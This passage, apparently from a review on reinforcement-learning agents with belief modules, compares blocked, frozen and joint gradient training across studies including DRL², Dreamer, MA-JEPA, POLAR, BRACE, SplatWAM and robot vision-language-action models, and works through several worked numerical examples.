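A blocked agent can look good simply because it is compared with a poor end-to-end agent. Earlier papers had reported that recurrent agents trained end-to-end did badly in many partially observable tasks. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) trained such agents with carefully chosen architectures and settings. Their agents learned faster and reached higher returns than specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments. The environments came from six earlier papers, which had used them to present their own methods. One of the six was *VariBAD*, whose encoder learned from prediction.

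The earlier papers almost all built the end-to-end agent differently. The length of history used in training ranged from a few steps to a whole episode. The baseline that Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues compared with their predictive agent used 25 steps. Some baselines received only observations, although adding other inputs, such as past rewards, could raise return by up to 30%.

Some agents use one recurrent memory for both the policy and the value estimator, and others give each its own. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, sharing a memory made the gradients larger and hindered learning. Task gradients can therefore damage a memory even when there is no predictive loss for them to interfere with. Ni and colleagues separated the two memories and still trained both with task gradients. This helps performance, but anyone inspecting the agent then has two memories to read, and their contents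 may conflict.

The tuned agents in the 2021 results used learning algorithms that reuse old experience, while many of the earlier baselines used algorithms that discard it. Because the comparison changed much more than the memory's training signal, it does not show that prediction is useless, only that a blocked agent's lead over an untuned end-to-end agent is weak evidence of the block's effect.

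### The DRL² algorithm

Kwon and colleagues wrote with this problem in mind. They noted that predictive methods often fail to beat well-tuned end-to-end agents in tasks that need long memories, and asked whether prediction alone could train such a memory. Their algorithm, DRL² (Decoupled Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning), has two sequence networks. One turns the history h into a summary φ(h), and the other, ψ, predicts future observations from that summary and a sequence of future actions. Training has four steps:

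1. In an optional burn-in phase, a random policy collects experience, and both sequence networks learn to predict it.
2. The networks take a gradient step on the predictive loss, which is cross-entropy for discrete observations and squared error for continuous ones.
3. The summary network stays fixed while PPO updates the policy.
4. The agent collects new experience, adds it to the data for prediction and returns to step 2.

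The design does not use the environment's hidden states. Kwon and colleagues point out that models which infer hidden states explicitly are much harder to train without the true states. The belief model in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses true states during training, so its performance cannot show how well a module would do with observations alone.

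In a first test, an agent had to reach an unknown location on a grid, guided by a noisy signal of whether its last move had brought it closer. DRL² reached about the same return as end-to-end training, but sooner. Versions of the module with lower predictive loss also had higher returns.

### Recalling a card from 64 steps ago

The clearest test of memory was a card game called RepeatPrevious. At every step the agent sees a card and must name the suit of the card dealt k steps earlier. During burn-in, a transformer learned to predict perfectly whether a guess would be right, even when k was 64, while a GRU struggled once k exceeded 10. Blocking task gradients does not remove an architecture's limits, so the agent's ability to learn the longer versions depended on whether it used a transformer or a GRU.

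What trained the memory here was a form of reward prediction. The next card gives the agent little reason to remember a suit from 64 steps ago. Each observation, however, also includes an indicator of whether the last guess was right, and this indicator is the reward in another form. If the four suits are equally likely, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A module that has forgotten the card must predict the indicator with an average loss of at least

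−0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.56

while a module that remembers it can bring the loss to zero. The predictive loss thus rewards memory at every step, including those where the agent guesses wrong.

Prediction was still hard to learn. As k increased, both networks took much longer to escape poor solutions, and their accuracy sometimes dropped even after they had found a good one. The agent's return closely followed prediction accuracy, both in this game and in another where it had to recite a sequence of cards in reverse. Training the transformer end-to-end needed far more experience because the policy could not improve until the memory worked. Kwon and colleagues regard the experience collected before then as wasted.

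The results also varied widely between runs, which Kwon and colleagues attribute mainly to whether burn-in had succeeded. In the best runs, the agent predicted perfectly and reached the maximum return of 1.

### When the policy is the bottleneck

In Minesweeper, Battleship and Concentration (a card-matching game), accurate predictions from the belief module were often not enough for the agent to perform well, and sometimes its return barely improved.

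To find out why, Kwon and colleagues bypassed the learned policy in the hardest version of Minesweeper. They ran the prediction network on every possible action and chose the one with the highest predicted chance of an immediate reward. This rule earned an average return of 0.1186. They then froze the summary network and trained new PPO policies on its output. The final return of these policies depended strongly on the number of episodes in each update.

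The summaries therefore contained useful information that PPO did not use when its batches were small. A low return from a blocked agent does not by itself show that its belief module has lost useful information. The simple rule also learned fastest in all the card and board games, probably because these games suit an agent that looks only one step ahead.

A weak policy also limits the belief module's training data, because an agent that loses early never sees later positions. In the hardest version of Concentration, the policy did no better than random guessing when trained with batches of 50 episodes, but improved steadily with batches of 200.

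### Noisy control with small and large batches

The last set of experiments used four simulated robots, with velocities missing from the observations and noise in the readings. These tasks need only a short memory, so the experiments mainly compared how much experience each method required. DRL² outperformed end-to-end training with 30 episodes per update. With 200, the end-to-end agent came close to the return DRL² had reached with 30, but learned more slowly.

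Kwon and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the policy gradients, which vary greatly from one small batch to the next. DRL² keeps this noise out of the memory. Data reuse could also explain the difference. DRL² can train its module repeatedly on stored experience, while PPO uses each batch for only a few updates, though a joint agent could also train on the same stored data.

The experiments did not include a joint agent, so none of the results separates the effect of blocking gradients from the effect of training on prediction. The main curves for the board and card games show the best runs, although a fuller set of curves averages at least three runs. The researchers tuned DRL² extensively for each environment. They also changed how some games present information, and they warn that their scores may not be directly comparable with published end-to-end results.

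In the original version of Concentration, each observation includes every card on the table. The module learned to predict these observations well but predicted the next reward poorly. In the hardest version, the agent never got beyond the early phase of the game. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the many irrelevant details and the rare rewards made it hard to connect an action with its result. They reduced the observation to the cards in play and a few codes for what had just happened, which left the rules unchanged but made the reward a larger part of what the module had to predict. This change gave the module some of the guidance that task gradients might otherwise have supplied.

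### What the Dreamer agents lose without reward gradients

The Dreamer experiments test whether a module can also do without reward prediction. DreamerV2's world model never receives policy or value gradients, but it normally learns to predict images, rewards and the end of the episode. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* reports versions of the agent in which either the image gradients or the reward gradients stop before they reach the model's internal state. In the second version, the reward predictor still learns from the internal state, but only the other losses shape that state.

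The paper's preferred score is the agent's result in each game divided by the human world record, capped at 1 and averaged over 55 games. The table also gives the median score relative to a professional player.

| Version | Share of world record | Median relative to a professional |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| No reward gradients | 0.24 | 1.68 |
| No image gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 |

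Without reward gradients, the agent did better in 15 games, worse in 22 and about the same in 18. Chance would often produce such a split. One average fell from 11.33 to 6.18 times the professional's score, but it depends mostly on a few games in which the professional played badly. An unrelated change to the network lowered that average by a similar amount without affecting the preferred score.

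This result is the strongest evidence so far that a module can support good play without any gradient derived from reward. It is limited as evidence about belief states for two reasons. Most of what matters in an Atari game is on the screen, so the agent needs little memory. The images also often reveal the reward, as when a brick disappears, so a module that predicts them accurately has already learned much of what the reward predictor needs.

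Without image gradients, the world model could learn only from rewards and episode endings, because policy and value gradients were also blocked. The collapse in performance therefore does not show that agents need prediction to play Atari. Rainbow and IQN, which learn from value estimates alone, scored 0.17 and 0.21 on the preferred measure.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* repeats the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. One version blocks the reward and value prediction gradients, and the other blocks the observation reconstruction gradients. Performance again depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients.

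The test also implies that some value gradient reaches the full DreamerV3's representations, although the world model's own losses contain no value term. This gradient probably comes from an additional value loss on replayed experience, which has a weight of 0.3. If so, the full agent's training is partly joint, and the version without reward and value gradients is the blocked one. The test would then be one of the few that compare the same agent with and without a value gradient training its memory. But the blocked version also loses the gradient from reward prediction, so a difference on any particular task could come from either change.

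### Two gradient routes in MA-JEPA

A more recent test found a possible benefit from gradients related to reward. In *MA-JEPA*, Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent sees only the area around it and has its own belief module. During training, a joint predictor takes the whole team's summaries and actions and predicts an encoding of what each agent will see next, rather than an image.

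Policy and value gradients do not reach the belief modules in any version of the agent. What Kaplowitz and colleagues varied was whether the joint predictor's errors could update them, through two routes:

- The outcome route carries gradients from predicting the reward, whether the episode continues and which agents are alive.
- The embedding route carries gradients from predicting the encoding of each agent's next observation, at a tenth of full strength.

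With reward and value gradients blocked, the belief modules still learn from their own predictive losses, and the joint predictor still learns all its forecasts. The table gives the average win rate over three battle scenarios, with three runs of each.

| | Embedding route open | Embedding route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome route open | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Outcome route closed | 69.8% | 73.9% |

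Opening both routes raised the win rate by 3.1 points, but opening only one lowered it. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of gradient complement each other, with outcomes directing the module towards what matters for winning and embeddings keeping it from discarding information it needs to predict later states.

The data are too noisy to establish this. The full agent's win rate varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points in one of these scenarios and 7.5 in another. With three runs each, the standard errors are about 8 and 4 points, as large as most of the differences in the table. The effects were also inconsistent, since closing the outcome route helped in the first scenario and hurt in the second, while closing the embedding route did the reverse.

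All four versions block policy and value gradients, so even a reliable difference between them would measure how much reward-related prediction in the module helps, not the effect of blocking those gradients. The version with both routes closed comes closest to a module that learns only from observations, and its win rate was not clearly lower than the full agent's.

Kaplowitz and colleagues also compared the full agent, MA-JEPA, with agents that do not learn a world model. Given the same amount of real experience, MA-JEPA won more often than the best of the other agents in seven of eight scenarios. In one of the hardest, it won 66% of battles and the others won none. However, the agents differ in far more than their gradients. MA-JEPA's policy also trains on the world model's predictions, which multiplies the experience it can learn from.

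### Noisy gradients and missing guidance

In these experiments, blocking task gradients can protect the memory from their noise, but it also removes information about what matters for the task, which can leave the memory without guidance on what to store.

The size of the noise is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose a memory has begun to store a cue that indicates which of two doors is the right one. Choosing that door adds 1 to the return, and the rest of the episode adds unpredictable rewards that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. At first the agent chooses at random. The policy gradient for the log-odds of following the cue is then

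+0.5 × return if the agent followed the cue, and −0.5 × return if it did not.

On average this is 0.25, which correctly favours following the cue, but its standard deviation is about 5. Averaging over 30 episodes leaves a standard error of 0.91, nearly four times the mean. With 200 episodes the standard error is 0.35, still larger than the mean.

Now suppose the agent later sees which door was right, and a predictor must forecast it from the same cue. Starting from a probability of 0.5, the gradient for the log-odds of the correct forecast is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in every episode. This gradient does not depend on the rewards from the rest of the episode, so it points in the right direction even after a single episode.

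Blocking keeps the policy gradient's noise out of the memory, but the policy head still has to learn from that noisy gradient. This fits the Minesweeper result, where the policy was poor despite good summaries. Joint training can reduce the noise in the memory by giving the task gradients less weight, but this weakens their useful signal in the same proportion.

Evidence that task gradients harm a predictive memory is limited. The shared memories of Ni and colleagues learned badly, but they had no predictive loss to stabilise them. Yang and colleagues' cooking agent did much worse when prediction and policy learning shared one memory, but the two agents also differed in other ways. Researchers who compared blocked and joint versions of the same agent more directly found no such harm. Stooke and colleagues' joint agents did at least as well as their blocked ones in the maze, laser tag and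 the difficult Atari games. Wayne and colleagues saw no obvious difference when they let policy gradients into MERLIN, and the agent did better with its return prediction than without it.

Examples of modules that lacked guidance from reward are easier to find. The Breakout encoder that relied on the paddle and the Concentration module that predicted the table but not the reward both resemble the one-bit memory that keeps the wrong cue. In both cases, the researchers recovered some or all of the lost performance by changing the training examples or the observations, while still blocking the reward and value gradients. The maze agent also improved when it trained more often on scenes linked to reward. But these remedies require the designer to know in advance what the module is likely to miss.

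Varying the batch size could distinguish the two mechanisms. If noise is the main problem, a joint agent should do worse than a blocked one with small batches and match it with large ones. If missing guidance is the main problem, the joint agent should do better even with large batches, and its advantage should shrink when the module also predicts reward or has more capacity. Kwon and colleagues' tests with 30 and 200 episodes could have distinguished these cases if they had included a joint agent.

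## Task performance with pretrained belief modules

An agent trained from scratch wastes much of its early experience because the policy head can learn little until the belief module produces useful output. Starting with a module that has already learned to predict avoids this, but the designer then has to decide whether to keep training the module on the predictive loss and whether to let task gradients reach it.

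| Treatment after pretraining | Predictive loss continues | Task gradients reach the module |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | No |
| Blocked training | Yes | No |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |
| Task-only fine-tuning | No | Yes |

Comparing a frozen module with a jointly trained one mixes two effects:

joint − frozen = (blocked − frozen) + (joint − blocked)

Suppose that continued training on prediction adds 15 points to an agent's score and the task gradients subtract 5. Joint training then beats the frozen module by 10 points, so the task gradients appear to help even though they lowered the score.

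### Choosing measurements with POLAR

In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared frozen, blocked and joint training of the same pretrained module in agents that choose which measurement to take next. In the main test, two sources lie at unknown points on a plane, and the agent picks 30 places to take a noisy reading that depends on the distance to each source. The agent's reward is the information it gains about the sources. The best choice depends only on the belief about the sources and the number of readings left.

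POLAR's belief module is TabICL, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables to predict a missing value from the other rows. Given the readings so far and a candidate place x, the module produces an internal vector r(x), which it uses to forecast the reading at x. The policy head uses r(x) and the share of readings left to score each candidate, and candidates with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. The head learns from reward, but the policy gradient stops at r(x), so reward does not train the module. Meanwhile, the module keeps learning to predict readings at 20 further points in each simulated task.

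With this blocked design, a lower bound on the information gained rose from 9.53 after 30,000 simulated readings to 13.60 after 3 million. Huang and colleagues plotted learning curves for three variants:

- With a frozen module, the agent roughly matched the best result of an earlier method called RL-BOED but fell clearly short of the blocked agent.
- With the same network trained from scratch, the agent learned much more slowly and was still clearly worse at the end of the budget.
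- With policy gradients also reaching the module, performance was severely degraded.

Huang and colleagues think noise in the policy gradient destabilised the module and weakened the benefits of pretraining. Their main experiments already limit this noise by crediting each choice only with its immediate gain in information. However, they tested only one joint variant on one task, so a smaller weight on the policy gradient might have been harmless.

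Other tests confirm that pretraining the module improves performance. When Huang and colleagues gave the policy head a frozen module with random weights instead, the final error in a task of choosing data points rose from 0.09 to 0.56, and the shortfall in a task of finding a function's highest point rose from 0.075 to 0.545.

The main advantage of pretraining is speed. In a task about inferring a person's economic preferences, POLAR reached 13.10 after a million samples, while RL-BOED reached 12.32. With longer training, their best results were nearly equal, at 14.11 for POLAR and 14.19 for RL-BOED. The sample counts leave out the data used to pretrain TabICL.

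### Does POLAR's module still hold the belief?

Huang and colleagues tested whether the module retained the belief by freezing the trained agent and fitting a decoder to the module's output after 30 readings. The decoder produced a probability distribution for each coordinate of each source. They fitted a similar decoder to the raw list of readings. Both decoders located the sources with a typical error of 0.04 on 2,000 new episodes, compared with 0.26 for guesses from the prior alone.

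The raw readings contain everything the agent could know, so the module had lost little information about where the sources were. The test is less informative about how easily that information can be read out. The decoder is itself an attention network, and it did no better with the module's output than with the raw readings, so a simple probe might have failed. The typical error depends only on the centre of each distribution, so it does not test whether the uncertainty is right. Huang and colleagues decoded only the blocked module, so the drop in performance under joint training could reflect either a damaged belief or a policy that failed to learn.

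They also point out a gap in the theory. TabICL forecasts one reading at a time, and even perfect forecasts of each reading do not determine how several readings vary together, as with the machine whose two symbols either match or differ. The gap matters most when the agent has to plan ahead.

Planning also depends on how the policy learns. In a pendulum test, early pushes reveal little but make later readings more informative. Crediting each push with all the later gains raised the score from 2.39 to 3.96, compared with 1.39 for random pushes. The belief module and policy were connected the same way in both versions, so the policy's training had limited the score, as in Minesweeper.

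### When only the encoding of the belief is learned

A belief module normally computes the belief and encodes it in a form the policy can use. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* studies only the encoding. A fixed program supplies the belief as a set of weighted points, called particles, each representing a possible hidden state. An encoder compresses the particles into a vector, which a PPO policy takes as input.

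The researchers pretrained encoders with either reconstruction, which trains the encoder to keep enough information to redraw the cloud, or task-specific pretraining, which trains it to predict a label the designer chose as relevant to the decision. They then either froze the encoder or let reward update it at a tenth of the normal learning rate. They dropped the pretraining loss in both cases, so the fine-tuned encoders had task-only fine-tuning, and no encoder had blocked training.

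In one task, Odd–Even, the agent has to identify the exact value of a hidden whole number between 1 and 50. Each observation is a nearby number that is odd if the hidden number is odd and even if it is even. The correct belief therefore assigns probability only to odd numbers or only to even numbers.

In the three beacon tasks, each cluster of particles shows where one of five survivors might be. In Beacon Sweep, the agent must visit all five. In Faint Beacon, it must go straight to the survivor whose cluster has the fewest particles, and in Diffuse Beacon, to the one whose cluster is most spread out. In Lantern Ant Tag, a four-legged robot must find and touch a moving target that it can detect only at close range.

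The table gives success rates for one encoder, the Set Transformer, which uses attention to compare particles with one another. For Beacon Sweep, it gives the share of survivors reached instead.

| Task | End-to-end | Reconstruction, frozen | Reconstruction, fine-tuned | Task label, frozen | Task label, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd–Even | 22% | 62% | 40% | 87% | 83% |
| Beacon Sweep | 21% | 87% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
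| Faint Beacon | 12% | 13% | 14% | 88% | 87% |
| Diffuse Beacon | 11% | 13% | 18% | 91% | 92% |
| Lantern Ant Tag | 43% | 40% | 44% | 36% | 45% |

The choice of pretraining target mattered far more than whether reward could update the encoder. In Odd–Even, the task label was the full correct belief, given as a probability for each number. All three encoders that process particles with neural networks reached 87% when frozen after this pretraining, and 82% to 85% when fine-tuned. The fine-tuned encoders were consistently a little worse, but all five runs in each condition started from the same pretrained encoder, so the reported errors do not include variation between pretraining runs.

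Reconstruction was enough for visiting every cluster but not for comparing clusters, probably because a tiny reconstruction error can reverse the comparison. If the smallest cluster has 10 of the 100 particles and the next smallest has 15, an encoder that reproduced them as 13 and 12 would misplace only 3% of the probability, but the agent would go to the wrong survivor. Fine-tuning on reward barely helped, and end-to-end training also failed.

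Pretraining on task labels can also discard information the agent needs. In Lantern Ant Tag, the label was the target's position, which trains the encoder to keep a single best guess, but an agent that must search also needs to know how uncertain that guess is. With another encoder, Deep Sets, success fell from 59% with end-to-end training to 30% when the encoder was pretrained on this label and frozen, and to 26% when it was pretrained and then fine-tuned.

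These results support freezing a module whose pretraining fits the task. They are weaker evidence for training on observations alone, because the labels that worked best for training the encoder in the beacon tasks specified which survivor to look for.

### A frozen belief about the user's goal

A pretrained belief did worse when frozen in BRACE, a system for helping people to steer a cursor or a robot arm. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, designed it for situations where the user is heading for one of several targets and the system does not know which. A belief module gives each target a probability. A policy then reads these probabilities and chooses how much to help, as a number γ between 0 and 1:

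movement = (1 − γ) × user's input + γ × expert controller's action

The module applies Bayes' rule to the user's inputs, treating an input as less likely the further it departs from the best one for a given target:

P(input | target) ∝ exp(−β × cost), where cost = 0.7 × error in direction + 0.3 × error in size

Farhadi and colleagues fitted β and the two weights to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets and got β = 10. On other recordings, the module's top choice was right 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% after three quarters.

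| Belief module | Success | Time to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then frozen | 81.5% | 4.13 s |
| Joint training from scratch | 90.7% | 3.49 s |
| Joint training after the shortest warm start | 93.4% | 3.25 s |
| Joint training after the longest warm start | 94.9% | 3.08 s |

Farhadi and colleagues explain that a belief can be well calibrated and still lead the system to help at the wrong times. With the frozen belief, the system might withdraw help in a narrow passage or start helping before the user's goal was clear. In joint training, the policy gradient adjusts the probabilities to prevent such mistakes.

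This explanation is incomplete, because a policy that also receives information about the surroundings could learn the right timing from a correct belief. The frozen belief may have been wrong near obstacles. Its formula measures how far the user's direction differs from the straight line to the target, so it counts steering round an obstacle as error. Suppose the user turns 45 degrees (0.785 radians) away from the true target and happens to point at another one. With β = 10, this single input favours the wrong target by a factor of exp(10 × 0.7 × 0.785), or about 240, before the module smooths its probabilities over time.

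In another of their tests, the policy received equal probabilities for all targets and took 3.96 seconds, slightly less than the 4.13 seconds it took with the frozen belief. If the conditions were otherwise the same, the frozen belief was no more useful than equal probabilities, which also suggests that it was inaccurate.

The joint updates combined a supervised loss with the reward signal, and no version of the module learned from the supervised loss alone, so the gain of 13.4 points over the frozen belief includes any benefit of further training. Farhadi and colleagues judged these versions by success, time and path efficiency, so it is also unclear whether the jointly trained probabilities still described what users wanted. If reward had adjusted the probabilities to improve the timing of help, they might mislead someone who read them to find out the user's goal.

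### Sharper predictions and fewer successes in SplatWAM

Lu, Senthilkumar and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test of the stop-gradient in *SplatWAM*. Their world model represents a scene as 2,048 coloured blobs in three-dimensional space and predicts how the blobs will change when a robot arm acts. After pretraining it on prediction for 40,000 steps, they added a policy that takes the world model's internal activations as input. For another 60,000 steps, the policy learned to copy recorded actions that led to a given goal, while the world model kept learning to predict.

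They measured predictions 16 steps ahead in decibels, where higher means closer to the real image. The pretrained model started at 24.02.

| Training | Prediction quality | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 24.36 dB | 46.7% |
| Joint, same predictive losses | 22.61 dB | 54.5% |
| Joint, without the loss on rendered images | 22.00 dB | 52.0% |

The blocked and joint agents in the top two rows were trained with the same predictive losses, so the comparison isolates the effect of the policy gradient. Letting that gradient into the belief module raised success by 7.8 points but lowered prediction quality by 1.75 dB, or about 50% more squared error. The success rate of the version without the rendering loss varied by about 2 points across three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Keeping the rendering loss slightly improved predictions without hurting the policy.

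The SplatWAM policy acts only on what the robot has observed, not on predicted futures, so sharper predictions could not directly help it. Joint training might have done more harm to an agent that planned with the model's predictions. Lu and colleagues also say that blocking the gradients slows the policy's learning, so longer training might narrow the gap.

Limited capacity is another possible cause. Joint training lets the imitation loss adjust the world model's 54 million parameters as well as the policy's, while blocked training restricts it to the policy's much smaller set. Testing a larger policy head would show how much of the drop in success comes from this difference rather than from information missing in the world model.

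### Gradient insulation in robot models

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions, and their developers face the same choice on a larger scale. They start with a model pretrained on images and text, called the backbone, and add a smaller network, called the action expert, that produces smooth movements. Task gradients can damage what the backbone has learned, although it is not necessarily a belief module because it need not remember earlier observations.

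The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) warns that adding an untrained action expert can harm the backbone's semantic knowledge and slow training. This can happen because, by the chain rule, the gradient reaching the backbone depends on the expert's weights, so the backbone at first changes to suit random weights. Suppose the expert multiplies a backbone feature, z = 1, by a random weight w, and the correct output is 1. The gradient of the squared error with respect to z is 2w(wz − 1), which is −0.5 when w is 0.5, so training raises the feature, but 1.5 when w is −0.5, so training lowers it.

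*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes a stop-gradient to prevent this. The expert reads the backbone through attention, in which each part of a network sends out queries, matches them against keys and collects the corresponding values. With subscript a for the expert and b for the backbone, and leaving out a scaling constant, the expert's attention becomes

output = softmax(Qₐ [sg(K_b), Kₐ]ᵀ) [sg(V_b), Vₐ]

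*FineART* (2026), which applies the method to a two-armed robot, shows that a stop-gradient keeps the expert's loss from affecting the backbone's parameters. Because the backbone never reads from the expert, the gradient could reach it only through the backbone's keys and values, and the stop-gradient blocks that path at every layer.

Insulation still lets an imitation loss train the backbone. The stop-gradient keeps out the expert's loss, but the backbone also learns to predict the same recorded actions as a sequence of discrete codes, so that its activations contain enough information to work out the actions. The gradients from this second loss reach the backbone without passing through the untrained expert.

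*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that robot models trained this way, such as π0.6, keep their ability to follow language. An earlier model, π0.5, also kept this ability better than its predecessor π0, although gradients from its expert reached the backbone. Its backbone was first trained on the discrete action codes alone, so the order of training may provide some of the same protection as a stop-gradient.

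*Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026) separately varies the two parts of insulation, which are whether the backbone learns from action codes and whether the expert's gradients reach it. The experiment tests all four combinations under three training schedules, including one that begins with the backbone frozen. Lu and colleagues report that blocking the expert's gradients can hurt control if the backbone does not also learn from action codes. That combination is the closest of the four to the blocked training of a belief module, because no loss based on future actions reaches the backbone. The successes of insulation are therefore poor evidence that a belief module can do without information from the task.

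### World models that learn about reward later

A world model can also train on prediction alone for a long period before it learns from reward. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, built a 350-million-parameter world model that largely follows the Dreamer 4 recipe. They trained it on video from 200 simulated tasks, at first with actions but no rewards. They later added a policy that learned to copy the recorded actions and a reward predictor whose gradients passed back through the part of the model that predicts what happens next.

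A planner tests the model on a task by using it to predict the results of different action sequences, then acting on the best one. Hansen and Wang ran this test on ten tasks the model had never encountered, where random actions scored 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned the model on 50 recordings of each task, collected in different ways.

| Recordings used for fine-tuning | Image reconstruction | Planning score |
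|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent that does nothing | 34.74 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven exploration | 36.05 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert play | 35.86 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 dB | 0.362 |

Fine-tuning doubled the image quality score even when the recordings showed an agent doing nothing, but planning got worse. One likely reason is that such recordings contain almost no information about what actions do. They also contain few rewards, so the reward predictor may have gotten worse too. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that continuing to train a pretrained module on prediction might do more harm than freezing it when the data is poor. These versions differ in their data and not in which gradients reach the model, so comparing them does not show whether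 the reward gradients helped.

In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) blocked even reward-prediction gradients from reaching the world model during pretraining. They used DreamerV3, whose world model normally learns to predict reward, and two variants of it. An exploration policy collected experience and was rewarded for surprise, novelty or control over its surroundings. A separate task policy and reward predictor learned from the real task reward behind a stop-gradient, so the world model learned only from the experience the exploration policy collected.

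In 25 tasks, the agent controlled a simulated body that had to move or balance, using readings from the body's joints. Many versions of the agent performed as well as one trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, an image-based game of gathering materials and making tools, the best version reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game from the start.

The shortfall in Craftax has at least two possible causes. The world model may have left out details that matter for reward, or the exploration policy may never have reached the later stages of the game, where a player needs tools to make other tools. DreamerV2 performed almost as well in Atari when its world model learned without reward gradients but its policy was still trained to maximize reward. This makes limited exploration the more plausible cause, though Atari requires less memory and planning than Craftax.

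Keller and colleagues also let task training change the world model later. They kept the world model and its stored experience but replaced the task policy, value estimator and reward predictor with new ones. They first trained these new components for 5,000 updates with the world model fixed, so that gradients from their random initial weights would not reach it. The agent then collected experience on the task, and gradients from reward prediction updated the world model. In Craftax, training the policy for longer on the fixed model could improve its initial performance but hinder later adaptation. A policy that has learned to exploit a fixed model may collect less varied experience, or may depend on features that change once the model starts learning again.

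### Why the results conflict

| Study | Task loss | Comparison | Better task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Reward | Frozen and blocked | Blocked |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward | Blocked and joint | Blocked, by a wide margin |
| Particle encoders with task labels | Reward | Frozen and task-only | Similar |
| Farhadi and colleagues | Reward | Frozen and joint | Joint |
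| Lu and colleagues | Imitation | Blocked and joint | Joint |

The results of Huang and colleagues and of Farhadi and colleagues need not conflict. In POLAR, training the belief module on prediction alone worked better than freezing it. If the same was true in BRACE, updating the goal belief by prediction alone might have recovered much, and perhaps all, of the lost performance, but nobody has tested this.

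The results of POLAR and SplatWAM do conflict, since both compared blocked with joint training. The most obvious difference is the task loss, which was imitation in SplatWAM and reward in POLAR. An imitation loss compares the agent's action with a recorded one at every moment, whereas a reward loss depends only on the outcomes of the actions the agent tried, so its gradients are much noisier. If this explains the conflict, SplatWAM's world model received a clear signal about what the policy needed, while POLAR's received mostly noise.

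Noise alone does not explain the other results. BRACE also updated its belief with a reward signal, and its performance improved, but its formula has only a few parameters, and a supervised loss continued to constrain them. In the particle study, the encoders pretrained on the correct belief lost no more than five points in Odd–Even when reward updated them, perhaps because it did so at a tenth of the usual rate. Lu and colleagues also gave their world model a lower learning rate than the policy. The harm in POLAR may therefore depend on how strongly the policy gradient acted on the module.

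Pretrained modules also differ in how much they can lose in further training. TabICL and the backbones of robot models learned from huge datasets, and a few thousand recordings or simulated tasks could not replace what they had learned. SplatWAM's world model had learned from recordings of the environment where the policy trained, and its predictive loss kept training it on those recordings. BRACE's belief had a simple formula that may not have suited the task, so changing it risked little.

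The predictive target also matters. In Odd–Even, pretraining on the correct belief gave the policy almost exactly what it needed, and reward added nothing useful. SplatWAM's model learned to predict the whole scene, including much that was irrelevant to any one goal. The policy gradient could make the relevant parts easier to use and the rest harder to use. If this is the main reason for SplatWAM's result, weighting the predictive loss toward the objects the robot handles should reduce the advantage of joint training. If the main reason is the blocked policy's small capacity, a larger policy head should reduce that advantage instead.

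## Tests with distracting or barely visible details

Training on observation prediction should help control least when large parts of the view are predictable but irrelevant, or when a tiny detail decides the reward. In both cases, a belief module with limited capacity can lower its predictive loss by storing facts that don't affect the reward, as in the one-bit memory example. Several benchmarks are designed to create these conditions, but most of the agents tested on them still learn to predict reward, so their scores are limited evidence about a module trained on observations alone.

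### How a pixel loss weights an image

A reconstruction loss usually adds up the squared errors of all the pixels, so an object contributes more the larger it is and the more it contrasts with its background. Suppose a 64 × 64 greyscale image, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a four-pixel white ball on a dark textured background, and the agent earns reward only by catching the ball.

If the decoder leaves out the ball, four pixels are wrong by about 1 each, which adds about 4 to the loss. The other 4,092 pixels vary around their average brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a decoder that draws only the average has a background error of 4,092 × 0.01, or about 41. Reducing that error by a tenth lowers the loss about as much as drawing the ball perfectly. With a busier background, whose standard deviation is 0.3, the error is 368, and a reduction of just over 1% has the same effect.

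Also predicting a reward of 0 or 1 would increase the benefit of tracking the ball by at most 0.25, which is too little to change this.

### Task objects a few pixels wide

In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) shrank the objects that matter in five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. The target for a two-link arm became a third of its original size, the ball that the agent must catch in a cup became a twelfth of its size, and the pole that it must balance became a twentieth of its width. When an object's height and width both shrink to a third, its weight in a pixel loss falls to a ninth.

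Their agent, R2-Dreamer, is DreamerV3 without the image decoder. A linear layer turns the summary into a vector k, and the loss compares k with the encoding e of the current image:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

Here Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between component i of k and component j of e, and α is 0.0005. The first term trains each component of k to match its counterpart in e. The second discourages different components from carrying the same information. An object's area has no direct effect on this loss, so a small object can count as much as a wall.

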